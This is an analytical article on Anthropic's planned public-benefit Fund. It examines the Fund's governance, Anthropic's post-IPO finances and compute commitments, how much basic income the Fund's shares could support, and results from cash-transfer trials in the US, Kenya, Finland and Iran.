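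### Should a company's board make these choices?

The Associated Press reported in October that LLCs have to disclose less than charitable foundations do. According to EconoTimes, Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, warned that if the Fund spends money in ways that ordinary charities don't, outsiders may struggle to judge how much good it does. A foundation's annual return would at least show outsiders who received money and how much the foundation spent on administration.

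Critics of large philanthropy often object that a private board is deciding how to spend public money. The Fund's money comes from Anthropic's stockholders, and taxpayers haven't subsidised the transfer with a charitable deduction, so it isn't public in the usual sense. But Anthropic has set the shares aside in the public's name, and seven directors could choose which towns, occupations or countries receive tens of billions of dollars. A worker the Fund passed over would have no vote and no right of appeal, both of which people refused a government benefit usually have.

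Vonk writes that Anthropic has deliberately disabled shareholder oversight, leaving only government oversight. Even that is weak for the Fund, because no charity regulator supervises it.

Anthropic justifies using an LLC by its flexibility. The Fund could start paying people in a region with sudden job losses before a legislature had acted. It could try payments in one place and grants to training colleges in another, then drop whichever worked worse. It could also pay everyone in a town without proving that each of them was poor. This flexibility would matter most if AI disrupted work quickly, but charities share many of these advantages, since they can also move fast, give cash and run experiments. The LLC's main extra freedoms are to pay people who aren't needy, keep a large stake in one company, and invest or campaign without the limits on charities, though Anthropic has promised not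 to use the Fund's shares for politics.

Anthropic could publish every grant, the rules for choosing recipients and yearly accounts for the Fund, and still give as quickly and in as many ways. CZI already publishes its grants, and Anthropic could require similar disclosure in the Fund's operating agreement before the first payment.

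## Is Anthropic financially strong enough to support the Fund?

In The Blaze, Laidlaw wrote that Anthropic is "bleeding cash" and that, if this continues, investment will dry up and so will the Fund. Neither outcome necessarily follows. A company can lose money for years while investors are eager to buy its shares, and a fund that already holds the shares doesn't need the company to raise more money.

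Laidlaw's article came out three days before Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the S-1, so the latest full accounts available to him ran through June.

### Is Anthropic losing cash?

The table gives Anthropic's 2026 results from the amended filing of 2 November, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first row is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

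| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to March | $4.7 billion | Loss of about $1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million |

Over the nine months, Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or less than four cents per dollar of revenue. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue, before interest, tax, and investment gains or losses. Third-quarter revenue was about twelve times its level a year earlier.

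Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on two costs. One was $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented under short-term contracts, which cost much more than capacity booked years ahead. Anthropic hasn't said how much more, but if the short-term rate was 50% higher, booking late added about $1.7 billion, three times the quarter's loss.

The other cost was a $2.0 billion charge for the shares with which Anthropic matches its employees' pledges to charity. Without this charge, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The match dilutes the other owners' stakes but doesn't use any of the company's cash. The Fund's gifts will also count as expenses, so a generous Fund would make Anthropic look less profitable, and losses caused by those gifts wouldn't mean that the Fund was in trouble.

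Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of the year at a positive $3.9 billion. This can't include money from investors, since Anthropic raised $65 billion from them in May alone. A company can take in more cash than it spends while reporting an operating loss, because some expenses, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash, and some customers pay in advance. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and had $131 billion on hand, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money since 2021.

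So Anthropic was not losing cash heavily in the first half of 2026, though it had before. The Associated Press's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) notes that the company has lost more than it has made and is still unprofitable under standard accounting rules.

### How did Anthropic lose $80.7 billion?

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but most of this was not spending. Its operating loss for the same months was $693 million. Mowshowitz attributes the net loss to Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

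Suppose an investor lends a company $100 through a note that converts into ten shares, each worth $10 at the time. The share price then rises to $40, so the note can be converted into $400 of stock. If the company records the note at its current value, it has to raise the debt from $100 to $400 and report a $300 loss, even though it has paid out no money. When the investor converts the note, the debt disappears and the investor becomes a stockholder.

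A loss of this kind grows as the company becomes more valuable. By the end of September, Anthropic's net loss for the year had reached $104 billion, and Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, also attributes most of it to the notes. The noteholders get shares for far less than the current price, which reduces the other owners' percentage stakes but not the company's cash. Mowshowitz regards the notes as already converted in practice, in which case losses from this source should stop.

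The $80.7 billion loss is poor evidence against the Fund, because the rise in Anthropic's value that produced it also made 5% of the company worth more.

### The bill for computing power

Anthropic's spending commitments give Laidlaw's worry much better support. Rijo reports that the company had signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $121.3 billion of that is to go to Google's cloud business. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

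| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | About $381 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | About $30 billion |

The lower two rows assume that the $451.6 billion Anthropic expects to incur before the end of 2030 includes the first year's bill.

Four quarters like the third would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than Anthropic's commitments for the coming year. Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other suppliers. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity, so it couldn't save much by shrinking.

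Anthropic has a large reserve of about $249 billion, made up of the $131 billion on hand and the $117.6 billion it received in November, before fees and whatever it has spent since. If revenue stopped growing now and stayed at $67.8 billion a year until the end of 2030, revenue and reserves would come to about $537 billion. After paying the $451.6 billion of commitments, Anthropic would have some $20 billion a year for everything else, and it would still owe $449 billion for later years. If revenue instead fell by 30% and stayed there, the commitments would use up all the revenue and reserves, and the company couldn't pay its staff without raising more money.

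Revenue rose 47% between the second quarter and the third. Two more quarters of growth at that rate would bring annualized revenue to about $146 billion, well above the average annual cost of the Fund's most expensive years. But growth had slowed sharply from the previous quarter, when revenue more than doubled. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others because its models had lost ground in practical quality, and he expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

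At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will produce, according to EconoTimes. If it books too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it books too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. The third quarter shows that booking too little is expensive as well. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. That is fairly cautious, but by the company's own forecasts it still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of doing worse. Anthropic has also signed more contracts since then.

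Anthropic's $6.2 billion of debt, which the Associated Press cites as a further strain, is small beside its $131 billion of cash. The AP's more serious warning is that Anthropic has ample cash for now but, given its spending plans, will probably run through it quickly if it can't raise more. Now that Anthropic has the November money, "quickly" looks too strong unless revenue falls. The warning is right about the longer term, because Anthropic has made commitments that assume it will be larger than it is today.

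### Have investors been put off?

Investors bought more Anthropic stock than the company first planned to offer, and at a higher price, although Laidlaw expected losses to drive them away. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing stockholders were selling 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81.3 billion of stock, up from the 825 million shares at $70 to $78 first planned. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more. By this time investors had been able to read about the third-quarter loss and the $900 billion of commitments.

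Demand also held up on the first day of trading. The shares closed 17% above the offering price while US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

The $26.0 billion private sale is weaker evidence of confidence because some of the money will come back to the buyers as sales. All seven, including AMD, Broadcom and Micron, make chips or memory or rent out computing capacity. In the S-1, Anthropic describes the main holders of its nonvoting shares as "strategic business partners". A pension fund that bought at $83 had no sales to gain, so its purchase is better evidence of what Anthropic is worth.

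News reports disagree about Anthropic's value partly because they count different shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) notes that the $1.5 trillion figure is a fully diluted valuation. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives a lower value at a higher share price of $97. The lower value fits a count of outstanding shares only, which number roughly 13.4 billion if Bot Mutiny's total from the earlier filing is adjusted for the larger sale.

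Many people were sceptical. The Associated Press reported that some feared a bubble, that some lenders saw no clear path to profit for AI companies, and that several technology companies had withdrawn plans to list. The $1.5 trillion valuation disappointed some because earlier expectations had been $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). On 23 November, as Anthropic's shares slid while other AI stocks surged, Moadel (2026) asked in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* whether the shares were heading for $75 or even $50, and pointed to the company's governance and the supply of shares.

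The share price fell as low as $73.85, below what the first buyers had paid, then rose 34% in a week. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) reports two remaining points from sceptics, that the chief financial officer sold $75 million of stock and that the end of the 180-day lock-ups could flood the market with shares. The insider sale is weak evidence, because executives with most of their wealth in one company have good reason to sell some of it. The lock-ups matter more to the Fund, which may want to sell shares at the same time as thousands of employees.

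Of the 17 analysts whose ratings Moadel lists, 14 recommend buying and three recommend holding, with an average price target of about $131. Analysts rarely recommend selling, so these ratings are only mild support.

Anthropic's shares reached a record $123.18 on 3 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives a closing price of $119.68, but the article is time-stamped three hours before the market closes, so this may be a midday price. The first milestone for adding shares to the Fund is $124.50, only 4% above that, although the price would have to stay above the milestone for months.

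Losses haven't stopped investors from funding Anthropic so far, but this period has been short and followed a year of extraordinary growth. Investors have tolerated losses while sales multiplied, and they may be less patient if sales stall.

### Why the share price matters more than this year's profit

Laidlaw's last claim was that the Fund would run out of money if investment did. The Fund already owns its shares and can keep them through any number of unprofitable years, but the amount it can give away depends on what buyers will pay for them. The claim would clearly be true if the Fund relied instead on yearly donations from Anthropic's profits or investors' money.

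That amount has changed a great deal. In October, *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) put the Fund's shares at $48 billion. They were worth $63 billion at the stock's low and about $101 billion on 3 December. They gained some $39 billion from the low in less than two weeks, while the latest accounts were still those for the third quarter.

Buyers pay for the profit they expect a company to make over many years, so the price can move this far without any change in current profit. At $119.68, Anthropic's fully diluted value is about $2.2 trillion. A mature, successful company might trade at 25 times its yearly profit. At that multiple, Anthropic would need to earn about $88 billion a year, which is more than its revenue at the third-quarter pace. So nearly all of the Fund's value depends on profits Anthropic has yet to make.

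Small changes in investors' expectations of those profits have large effects on the Fund's value. Suppose investors think Anthropic is equally likely to be worth $4 trillion or $0.4 trillion, an average of $2.2 trillion. If good news persuades them that the higher value has a 60% chance, the average rises to $2.56 trillion and the Fund gains 16%, even though Anthropic hasn't earned any more money. Bad news has the opposite effect. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) quotes one explanation that attributes the first day's swings to "wildly different opinions" about the company's future profitability.

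This also means that part of Laidlaw's argument holds. If investors refused to buy new shares from Anthropic, they would be unlikely to pay much for the Fund's existing ones. Anthropic might also have to issue many shares at a low price to cover its computing bills, which would shrink the Fund's percentage stake on top of the fall in price. So the Fund could run out of money if investors lost faith in Anthropic's future profits. A few more quarters of small operating losses wouldn't cause this if investors still expected large profits later.

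The Fund should have no trouble finding buyers in ordinary times. To raise $5 billion at $120 a share, it would need to sell about 42 million shares, and EconoTimes reports that about 118 million were traded on 3 December alone. Selling the entire holding at once would be harder, because it is three-quarters the size of the public offering, which took two of the biggest investment banks and many others to sell.

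### Would the Fund have money when people need it?

If the Fund is meant to help people who lose their jobs to AI, its value when that happens matters more than its average value. The table shows what the Fund's current shares would be worth in three possible futures. The share prices are illustrations, not forecasts.

| What happens | Illustrative share price | Value of the Fund's shares | Need for payments |
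| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI displaces workers and Anthropic profits | $280 | $237 billion | High |
| AI displaces workers but the profit goes elsewhere | $20 | $17 billion | High |
| AI disappoints | $20 | $17 billion | Low, unless a crash causes a recession |

The Fund works best if AI displaces workers and Anthropic profits. Employers would be paying Anthropic for work their staff used to do, so part of the money once spent on wages would become Anthropic's revenue, and the Fund would grow as the need for it grew. The Fund could hold more than $500 billion at $280, the third milestone, if the board had added the full 2% each time. The money might also arrive before workers lose their jobs, since share prices rise when investors expect profits and employers may take years to reorganise.

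Politics could weaken Anthropic's ability to support the Fund. The Associated Press reports that newly elected Democrats in Congress have promised to crack down on the AI industry, and the incoming governors of Texas and Georgia have promised to stop new data-centre construction. Mass layoffs would strengthen such demands. A tax on AI companies to support displaced workers, which Amodei himself suggested in June, would also lower the value of Anthropic's shares. The Fund would then have less to give, but the government would have more money to support those workers.

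The outcome is much worse if AI displaces workers and the profit goes to someone other than Anthropic. Suppose five companies sell systems that can do a bookkeeper's job equally well. Employers will choose the cheapest, and competition will push the price down towards the cost of running the models. The bookkeepers would still lose their jobs, but the gains would go to employers, to their customers through lower prices, and perhaps to chip makers, while Anthropic would still have to pay for its computing capacity. If competition cut Anthropic's prices by 30% and it sold no more than before, all of its revenue would be needed to meet the commitments.

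Some evidence suggests this could happen. Amodei's remark that a shortage of capacity could send customers to competitors implies that customers can switch easily. Growth slowed in the third quarter when rivals' models improved. And on Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic argues that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

On the other side, Rijo reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which means that by September, customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much with Anthropic. That is remarkable demand, but it doesn't prove loyalty, because the same customers may have increased their spending with OpenAI just as much.

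The Fund could partly protect itself by selling some of its Anthropic shares now, while the price is high, and buying government bonds or shares in many other companies. It would gain less if Anthropic beat its rivals, but it would still have something to pay out if a rival won. Nothing Anthropic has announced requires or forbids this.

Even then, Anthropic's ownership of the Fund would be a weakness. In a bankruptcy, creditors such as the computing suppliers could normally claim that ownership, and with it the bonds and cash that Anthropic had set aside for the public. Money would be safe if it had already reached its recipients, or if Anthropic had earlier placed it in a separate trust that creditors couldn't touch.

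If AI disappoints, the Fund loses most of its value for a different reason. The systems prove too unreliable to replace many workers, customers stop increasing their spending, and Anthropic has contracts for far more computing capacity than it can use. It could try to resell the capacity, but other AI companies would be doing the same. Laidlaw's argument fits this scenario best, because the AI business as a whole turns out to be unsustainable. People would also need the Fund least in this scenario, since most of them would still have their jobs.

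Workers might still lose their jobs for a while. AI companies and their suppliers have borrowed and spent so much on data centres that a collapse in the industry could cause a recession, with layoffs among builders, chip workers and people outside the industry. The Fund would then be nearly empty, and laid-off workers would have to rely on unemployment insurance.

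## How much basic income could the Fund pay for?

Even with Anthropic's shares near a record, the Fund could pay each American only about a dollar a month without running out of money. It could instead pay a useful income to a few hundred thousand people in the United States, or to several million in a poor country.

The calculations below value the Fund at $75 billion, 5% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at the public offering. That works out to about $89 for each of the Fund's 847 million shares, close to the stock's closing price on its second day of trading.

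Taking 5% of a published valuation gives only a rough estimate of what the Fund's shares are worth, because news outlets count different shares. On 3 December, the Fund's shares were worth about $101 billion, but 5% of the valuation in ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) was $110 billion, and 5% of the valuation in *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026), from the Chinese business news service 第一财经, was $79 billion.

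The share price also moves fast. On 4 December it reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m., according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). That drop cut the Fund's value by $8 billion within minutes of the market opening. The payments below are proportional to the share price, so they would be 40% higher at the record.

### Dividing the Fund among all Americans

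The United States had 341,784,857 residents on 1 July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026). Of these, 72,021,348 were under 18, which leaves 269,763,509 adults.

If the Fund sold everything for $75 billion and divided the money equally, each resident would get a single payment of $219. To pay people every year, it would have to spend only part of its value at a time. At a payout rate (the share of its value that a fund spends each year) of 4%, it could spend $3 billion in the first year. That is $8.78 per resident, or 73 cents a month, which might be less than the cost of sending it.

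| Who owns the shares | Value | One-time payment per resident | Yearly payout at 4% | Per resident per year | Per adult per year, if only adults are paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Fund (5%) | $75 billion | $219 | $3 billion | $9 | $11 |
| Everyone in the "roughly 20%" | $300 billion | $878 | $12 billion | $35 | $44 |
| A fund that owned all of Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | $4,389 | $60 billion | $176 | $222 |

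The second row is optimistic, since the co-founders and employees will choose their own causes for the other 15 percentage points and have given no sign of wanting to pay every American. Even if Anthropic gave away the entire company, as in the hypothetical third row, each adult would get less than $19 a month, so the size of the Fund's stake isn't the main obstacle.

A higher payout rate would help only for a while. Anthropic hasn't set a rate, and 4% is a common choice for funds meant to last. An endowment that earns 7% a year on its investments, with inflation at 3%, can spend about 4% and keep its buying power. The Fund earns no dividends, so it would have to sell 4% of its shares each year, about 34 million shares in the first year. The share price would then have to rise about 4.2% a year to keep the payments level in dollars, and faster to keep up with inflation. If the price stayed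 flat, the Fund would have two-thirds of its shares left after ten years. At a 10% payout rate, it could start by paying $22 per resident, but after ten years at a flat price it would have only about a third of its shares.

The payments would also be erratic. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, which added about $12 billion to the Fund's value, or four years of payouts. Endowments often handle such swings by basing each year's spending on their average value over several years. The Fund could do the same, though after a lasting crash it would sell a larger part of its holding to keep the payments up.

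### What would a national basic income cost?

Paying $1,000 a month to every adult in the country would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. The Fund's $3 billion would cover eight hours of payments, and its whole $75 billion would cover eight and a half days. A fund with a 4% payout rate would need about $81 trillion to cover the full cost, or 54 times Anthropic's value at the offering.

Supporters of basic income object to figures like $3.2 trillion because these are gross costs, the total of all payments. A government would take much of the money back in taxes, often from the same people who received it. The remainder is the net cost, the amount that moves from some people to others.

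Suppose a government pays every adult $12,000 and funds it with a 40% tax on all other income. Someone who earns $10,000 pays $4,000 in tax and comes out $8,000 ahead. Someone who earns $30,000 pays $12,000 and breaks even. Someone who earns $100,000 pays $40,000 and comes out $28,000 behind. The gross cost of paying all three is $36,000, but the net cost is only the $8,000 that the first person gains.

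The World Economic Forum's *The cost of universal basic income might be lower than you think* (2017) uses this method and the same tax rate to estimate a net cost of around $900 billion a year for $12,000 per adult citizen and $4,000 per child. Paying those amounts to all of today's residents would cost $3.5 trillion gross. Georgetown University reports that the basic-income scholar Karl Widerquist used 2015 data to estimate a cost of $539 billion for $12,000 per adult and $6,000 per child. His estimate is lower than the Forum's despite the larger payment to children, partly because he takes back 50 cents of each dollar of other income. A single adult then breaks even at $24,000 rather than $30,000, and fewer people gain overall.

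Net cost is the better measure of how much a basic income redistributes, but gross cost still matters. The government has to collect the money before it can send it out, and a tax of 40% or 50% on top of existing taxes could discourage people from working.

The gross cost matters even more for the Fund, because a company can't tax anyone. If the Fund sent $12,000 to every adult, it would need the full $3.2 trillion, and any tax on the payments would go to the government. The government would also keep any savings on existing benefits. If a payment from the Fund made a family ineligible for food assistance, the family would gain less than the Fund spent.

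The Fund could bring its spending closer to the net cost by reducing payments as people's other income rose, but that would be a means test, and the scheme would no longer be a UBI. Alternatively, the government could run the basic income and accept the Fund's $3 billion as a contribution, which would cover about 0.6% of Widerquist's net cost. A fund would need $13.5 trillion to cover all of it at a 4% payout rate.

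The Fund couldn't afford to pay a basic income only to poorer people of working age either. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes universal basic income, estimates in *Universal Basic Income* that paying $1,000 a month to everyone aged 20 to 64 with an income below three times the poverty level would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. That is a third of the cost of paying every adult, but still more than 360 times what the Fund could spend.

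### What if Anthropic keeps growing?

If Anthropic grew, the Fund's shares would be worth more, and the board could add up to 2% each time the share price rose 50%. In a simple example with round numbers, Anthropic starts at $1 trillion and grows by 50% five times, to about $7.6 trillion. If the Fund starts with 5% and gains two percentage points at each step, it ends with 15%, worth $1.14 trillion. A 4% payout would then be about $46 billion a year, or $170 per adult.

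Under the S-1, the steps start from the offering price of $83, so the fifth milestone is further off, at about $630 a share. At that price, if the board had added the full 2% each time and Anthropic had issued no other shares, the company would be worth nearly $13 trillion and the Fund would hold 13.6% of it. Each adult could get about $258 a year, or $21 a month. Without the added shares, each adult would get only $79 a year, so most of the payment would depend on additions the board can refuse to make.

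This would take extraordinary success. If investors valued Anthropic at 25 times its yearly profit, as they might a mature company, it would need to make a profit of about $510 billion a year. In the third quarter, its revenue was running at $68 billion a year.

To pay every adult $1,000 a month, the Fund would have to pass its twelfth milestone. Anthropic would then be worth more than $300 trillion and, at the same multiple, would earn about $13 trillion a year, roughly two-fifths of US GDP in 2025. If AI transforms the economy, total output may be far larger by then, and cheaper goods may make a smaller payment go further. But if one company were earning that much, a government would have strong reasons to tax it and wouldn't need to rely on its board to give voluntarily.

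### What could $3 billion a year do?

Three billion dollars a year would pay 250,000 people $12,000 each. Even Wyoming, the least populous state, has 461,419 adults, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026). Paying all of them $12,000 would cost $5.5 billion a year. But the Fund could pay every adult in Wyoming a basic income of about $540 a month, regardless of their other income.

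If the Fund paid displaced workers instead, it could support them through a serious shock to one occupation. The United States had about 1.5 million bookkeeping and accounting clerks in 2023. If AI eliminated one in six of those jobs, the Fund could pay each displaced clerk $12,000 a year. It couldn't cover a similar loss among office workers in general. US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people even in an ordinary month, though many soon find other work. Limiting the payments to six months would let the Fund help twice as many people each year.

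Futurism quotes the Nobel-winning economist Joseph Stiglitz, who was asked about basic income in Scotland and said that when money is scarce, "there needs to be some targeting". That argument is strong for a fund of this size, because $11 a year would make little difference to most people, while $12,000 could keep someone in their home after a layoff.

Targeting has its own costs, which would be high here because it is hard to tell who has lost a job to AI. An employer may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, or not mention AI when it was the cause. A graduate who can't find work because software now does the junior jobs hasn't lost a job, so they wouldn't appear on any list of layoffs. Paying everyone in a badly affected town avoids these judgements, but some of the money goes to people who don't need it. The best choice depends on how concentrated the losses are. Paying everyone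 in a town wastes little if its main employer has replaced most of its staff, but if the same number of layoffs are spread across the country, the Fund would have to pick out individuals.

The Fund could support many more people in a low-income country. The charity GiveDirectly has given people in its long-running basic-income programme in Kenya about $22.50 a month, or $270 a year. If a fifth of the budget went on delivery, each recipient would cost about $340 a year, and $3 billion would support nearly nine million people, roughly the adult population of Rwanda. The $12,000 that would go to one American could support about 35 people at the Kenyan rate.

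So the Fund could already afford a modest national basic income in a small, poor country. In Rwanda, the payments would amount to about a sixth of yearly output, enough to push up prices if local farms and shops couldn't supply more. The government would also have to agree to let a foreign company pay its whole adult population. The scheme would do little for the workers Anthropic mentioned in October, since most people in poor rural areas don't hold the office jobs that AI threatens first. It would still fit the phrase "specific populations", and Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, not only Americans.

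### Would the shares really raise $75 billion?

The one-time payment of $219 is based on selling all the Fund's shares at the quoted price, which almost certainly isn't possible. A quoted price is what someone paid for the last few shares sold, and buyers at that price may want only a few million more. To sell 847 million, the Fund would also need buyers who think the shares are worth less. If the price fell steadily by 20% during the sale, the average share would sell for 10% below the starting price. The Fund would then raise $67.5 billion instead of $75 billion, and the difference would equal two and a half years of payouts.

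Investors might also take a sudden sale of all the Fund's shares as a sign that the stock is overpriced, because Anthropic's directors control the Fund and know more about the company than outsiders do. The Fund could reduce this suspicion by publishing a schedule of sales in advance and keeping to it.

The November offering gives a rough idea of the discount a very large sale can require. Buyers paid $83 a share, 26% less than the first trade on the Nasdaq, which was at $111.50 according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*, and 15% less than that day's close. The Fund would probably need a smaller discount, because companies often price a first offering low to attract investors to an untested stock, and Anthropic's shares now trade daily. Fees were much smaller than the discount. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of the $117.6 billion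 it raised in the offering and the private sale.

Heavy trading doesn't prove that there are enough buyers for the Fund's 847 million shares. By shortly after noon on the first day, investors had traded 312 million shares, equal to more than a third of the Fund's holding, and the price had dropped from $111.50 to $96. Many of those trades probably came from short-term traders passing the same shares back and forth, whereas the Fund would need people to buy shares and keep them.

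Selling 34 million shares over a year would hardly affect the yearly payout, since it means selling only about 135,000 each trading day. Selling the whole holding evenly over a year would mean 3.4 million shares a day. The market could probably absorb even that, but the price could fall before the Fund had finished selling.

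## What happens when people are given regular cash?

No country has permanently paid its whole population enough to live on, but governments and charities have run schemes that lack only one or two of those features. Laidlaw wrote in The Blaze that basic income, which he defines as a regular payment that covers the cost of living, has "never actually been implemented before". He linked those words to a page about countries that have tried it, on the website of the Basic Income Earth Network, an international group of researchers and supporters. His claim is correct if he means a lasting national scheme.

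### Has anyone tried a basic income?

Iran came closest to a universal basic income on a national scale. In December 2010 its government cut subsidies for fuel and bread and began paying households 455,000 rials (then about $45) a month per member. The money reached more than 70 million people, with no means test or work requirement, and was worth over a quarter of the median household's income. It went to the head of the household rather than to each person. The government didn't raise the amount as prices soared, so it lost most of its value. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no sign that recipients in general had worked less, though people in their twenties may have.

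Mongolia paid its citizens out of mining revenue for about two years, until 2012. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents every year since 1982, but far less than they need to live on. In Kenya, GiveDirectly has promised every adult in some villages 12 years of payments that cover basic needs. Most American pilot programs have paid a few hundred poor people for a year or two.

So Laidlaw's claim is wrong about small or local basic incomes, the only kinds the Fund could afford. The table shows the four best-studied cases, including a trial by OpenResearch, an American nonprofit.

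| Place | Who received the money | Payment | Duration | Effect on work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas and Illinois (OpenResearch) | 1,000 people on low incomes, compared with 2,000 who got $50 a month | $1,000 a month | 3 years | Share with jobs fell by 4.1 percentage points |
| Kenya (GiveDirectly) | Every adult in 195 villages, compared with 100 unpaid villages | $0.75 a day, or about $500 at once | 12 years, 2 years or one-off | No change overall, but a shift from wage work to self-employment |
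| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | 2 years | Almost none in the first year |
| Alaska | Nearly every resident | Around $2,000 a year | Since 1982 | No change in employment; more part-time work |

### Texas and Illinois: a little less work, more spending

The OpenResearch trial gave people aged 21 to 40 $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023. Their households had earned about $29,900 a year on average, so the payments raised their income by about 40%. OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million that the trial paid out, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*. Altman has since said that cash alone won't be enough, as Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*.

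*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) compared the recipients with the people who got $50. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by about as much. Not counting the payments, a recipient's own income was about $1,800 a year, or 5%, lower. The household earned about 28 cents less for each dollar paid out.

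The estimated fall in employment is 2.3 percentage points based on recipients' survey answers and 6.6 points based on employers' reports to state agencies, which miss some gig and contract work. The researchers prefer a combined estimate of 4.1 points. Older articles, such as the Digital Government Hub's summary, often quote about 2 points, which comes from an earlier version of the study.

Recipients reported spending $284 more a month, a rise of about 7%, with the largest share going on everyday goods and services. Their households also earned roughly $270 a month less. Together, these changes account for just under $560 of the $950 difference between the two groups' payments. Recipients saved almost nothing on balance, so the researchers think most of the remaining money went on spending that people forgot to report.

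Recipients spent their extra free time mainly on leisure. They became more interested in starting a business, but the researchers couldn't detect any increase in the number who did. In theory, people with extra money can hold out for a better job, but the researchers found no improvement in pay or working conditions. Recipients felt better in the first year, but the gain had faded by the second.

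### Kenya: should the money come all at once?

Researchers randomly assigned the 295 villages in GiveDirectly's trial to four groups. In 44 villages, each adult gets $0.75 a day, paid monthly, for 12 years. In 80 villages, adults got the same monthly payments for two years, and in 71 they got about $500 in two instalments two months apart. The other 100 villages got nothing. *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya* (Banerjee, Faye, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a survey done after about two years, when all three paid groups had received similar amounts.

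In the villages promised cash for 12 years, the number of businesses outside farming rose by 25%, and their profits nearly doubled. People did less paid farm work and more work for themselves, but their total hours didn't change. Reports of depression fell substantially.

The lump sum clearly did better than two years of monthly payments at creating businesses. The estimates also favor the lump sum over monthly payments that recipients expected to continue for ten more years, but those differences were small enough to be chance. OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) reported that lump-sum recipients "did best", even compared with that long-term group.

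The likely reason is that starting a business takes a large sum up front. Suppose a market stall costs $300. Someone with $500 in hand can buy it right away, but an adult who gets $23 a month would have to save every payment for 13 months. With a two-year promise, less than a year of payments would then remain to support the new stall, so saving may not seem worthwhile. With a 12-year promise it may, and people with that promise were far more likely to join savings clubs, in which members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot.

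However, the lump sum improved mental health less than either kind of monthly payment. Its recipients had taken on the risk of a new business and had no further payments to rely on.

The 12-year promise costs nearly $3,300 per adult, more than six times the lump sum, which makes lump sums look very good in the early results. But the long-term group still had ten years of payments to come, and a survey at two years can't measure what they will do with that money. *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* includes comments from outside evaluators, who asked for a direct comparison of people's gains with the cost of the transfers and warned about relying on what recipients report about themselves. Two of the paper's authors are also unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

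In a 2025 working paper on cash in rural Kenya, Michael Walker, Edward Miguel and colleagues found that one-off payments of $1,000 to poor households cut deaths before age one by nearly half, though the benefit largely disappeared once the money was gone. Mothers worked much less around the time of birth, which shows that a fall in work can be a good result. Mullich (2026), in *GiveDirectly*, calls the paper a landmark.

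### Finland: cash for people without jobs

The Finnish trial is the only one of the four that selected people because they were unemployed, so it most closely resembles paying workers displaced by AI. The government randomly chose 2,000 people on basic unemployment benefits, and they couldn't refuse to take part. They received €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, about what their benefits had been worth after tax. Unlike before, they didn't have to look for work, and they kept the money if they found a job.

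On average, someone who found work at €2,000 a month therefore came out about €1,150 ahead after taxes and lost benefits, compared with €690 under the ordinary rules. Yet *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) found that recipients worked only 1.5 days more in the first year than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days. The difference could easily be due to chance.

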